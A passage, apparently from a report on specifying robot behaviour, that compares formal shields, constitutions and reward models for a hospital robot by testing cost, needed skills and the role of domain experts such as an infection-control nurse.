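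The researchers also had to find out which data worked. For example, they trained and tested models with and without the rewriting step to learn how much the advice dataset depended on it. Other developers can reuse the finding, so this part of F should shrink as more such results become public.

Adapting the text to a new environment may take only one sentence, but c can be large. Suppose a hospital wants evidence that the robot's model breaks the rules in fewer than 0.1% of conversations. With the usual 95% interval, about 3,700 test conversations without a failure would be enough. If another model grades them and people review one in twenty, spending five minutes on each, their review takes about 15 hours.

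If people had to decide a quarter of the cases, it would take 77 hours. That share is plausible for difficult conversations, since the models that judged compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec for Zhang, Sleight and colleagues disagreed at about that rate. The hospital also needs test conversations that resemble its own. A language model can write these, but someone who works at the hospital has to judge whether they are realistic.

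Developers have to rerun the tests after a repair, because further training can change behaviour that had already passed. Adding a formula to a shield can also cause problems elsewhere, but a program does most of the rechecking, so people do less of the work.

### Different skills

The approaches require different skills, so their hours of work are not interchangeable. A robot maker can hire 6,400 raters who work at the same time, but few engineers understand temporal logic, braking distances and hospital routines well enough to design a shield. Specification patterns and automatic translation reduce the need to know logic, but the maker still needs someone who can model the robot and test its sensors.

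A hospital's staff may well be able to draft a constitution, which takes clear writing and good judgement about conflicts between principles. Turning the text into training data and measuring the result takes machine-learning specialists, and the hospital will usually have to rely on the developer for them.

All three approaches need somebody like the infection-control nurse who knows that the robot's wheels can carry bacteria between wards. If the manufacturer uses formulas, an engineer has to translate what she knows into them, and the experiment by Siu and colleagues suggests that she may approve a wrong translation. If it uses a constitution, she can write the sentence herself, but she needs a specialist to find out whether the robot follows it. If it uses a reward model, she can mark down clips of the robot going straight from one ward to another. But if she is one of five raters and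 the other four see nothing wrong, the procedure used for HelpSteer3 would discard her score as an outlier.
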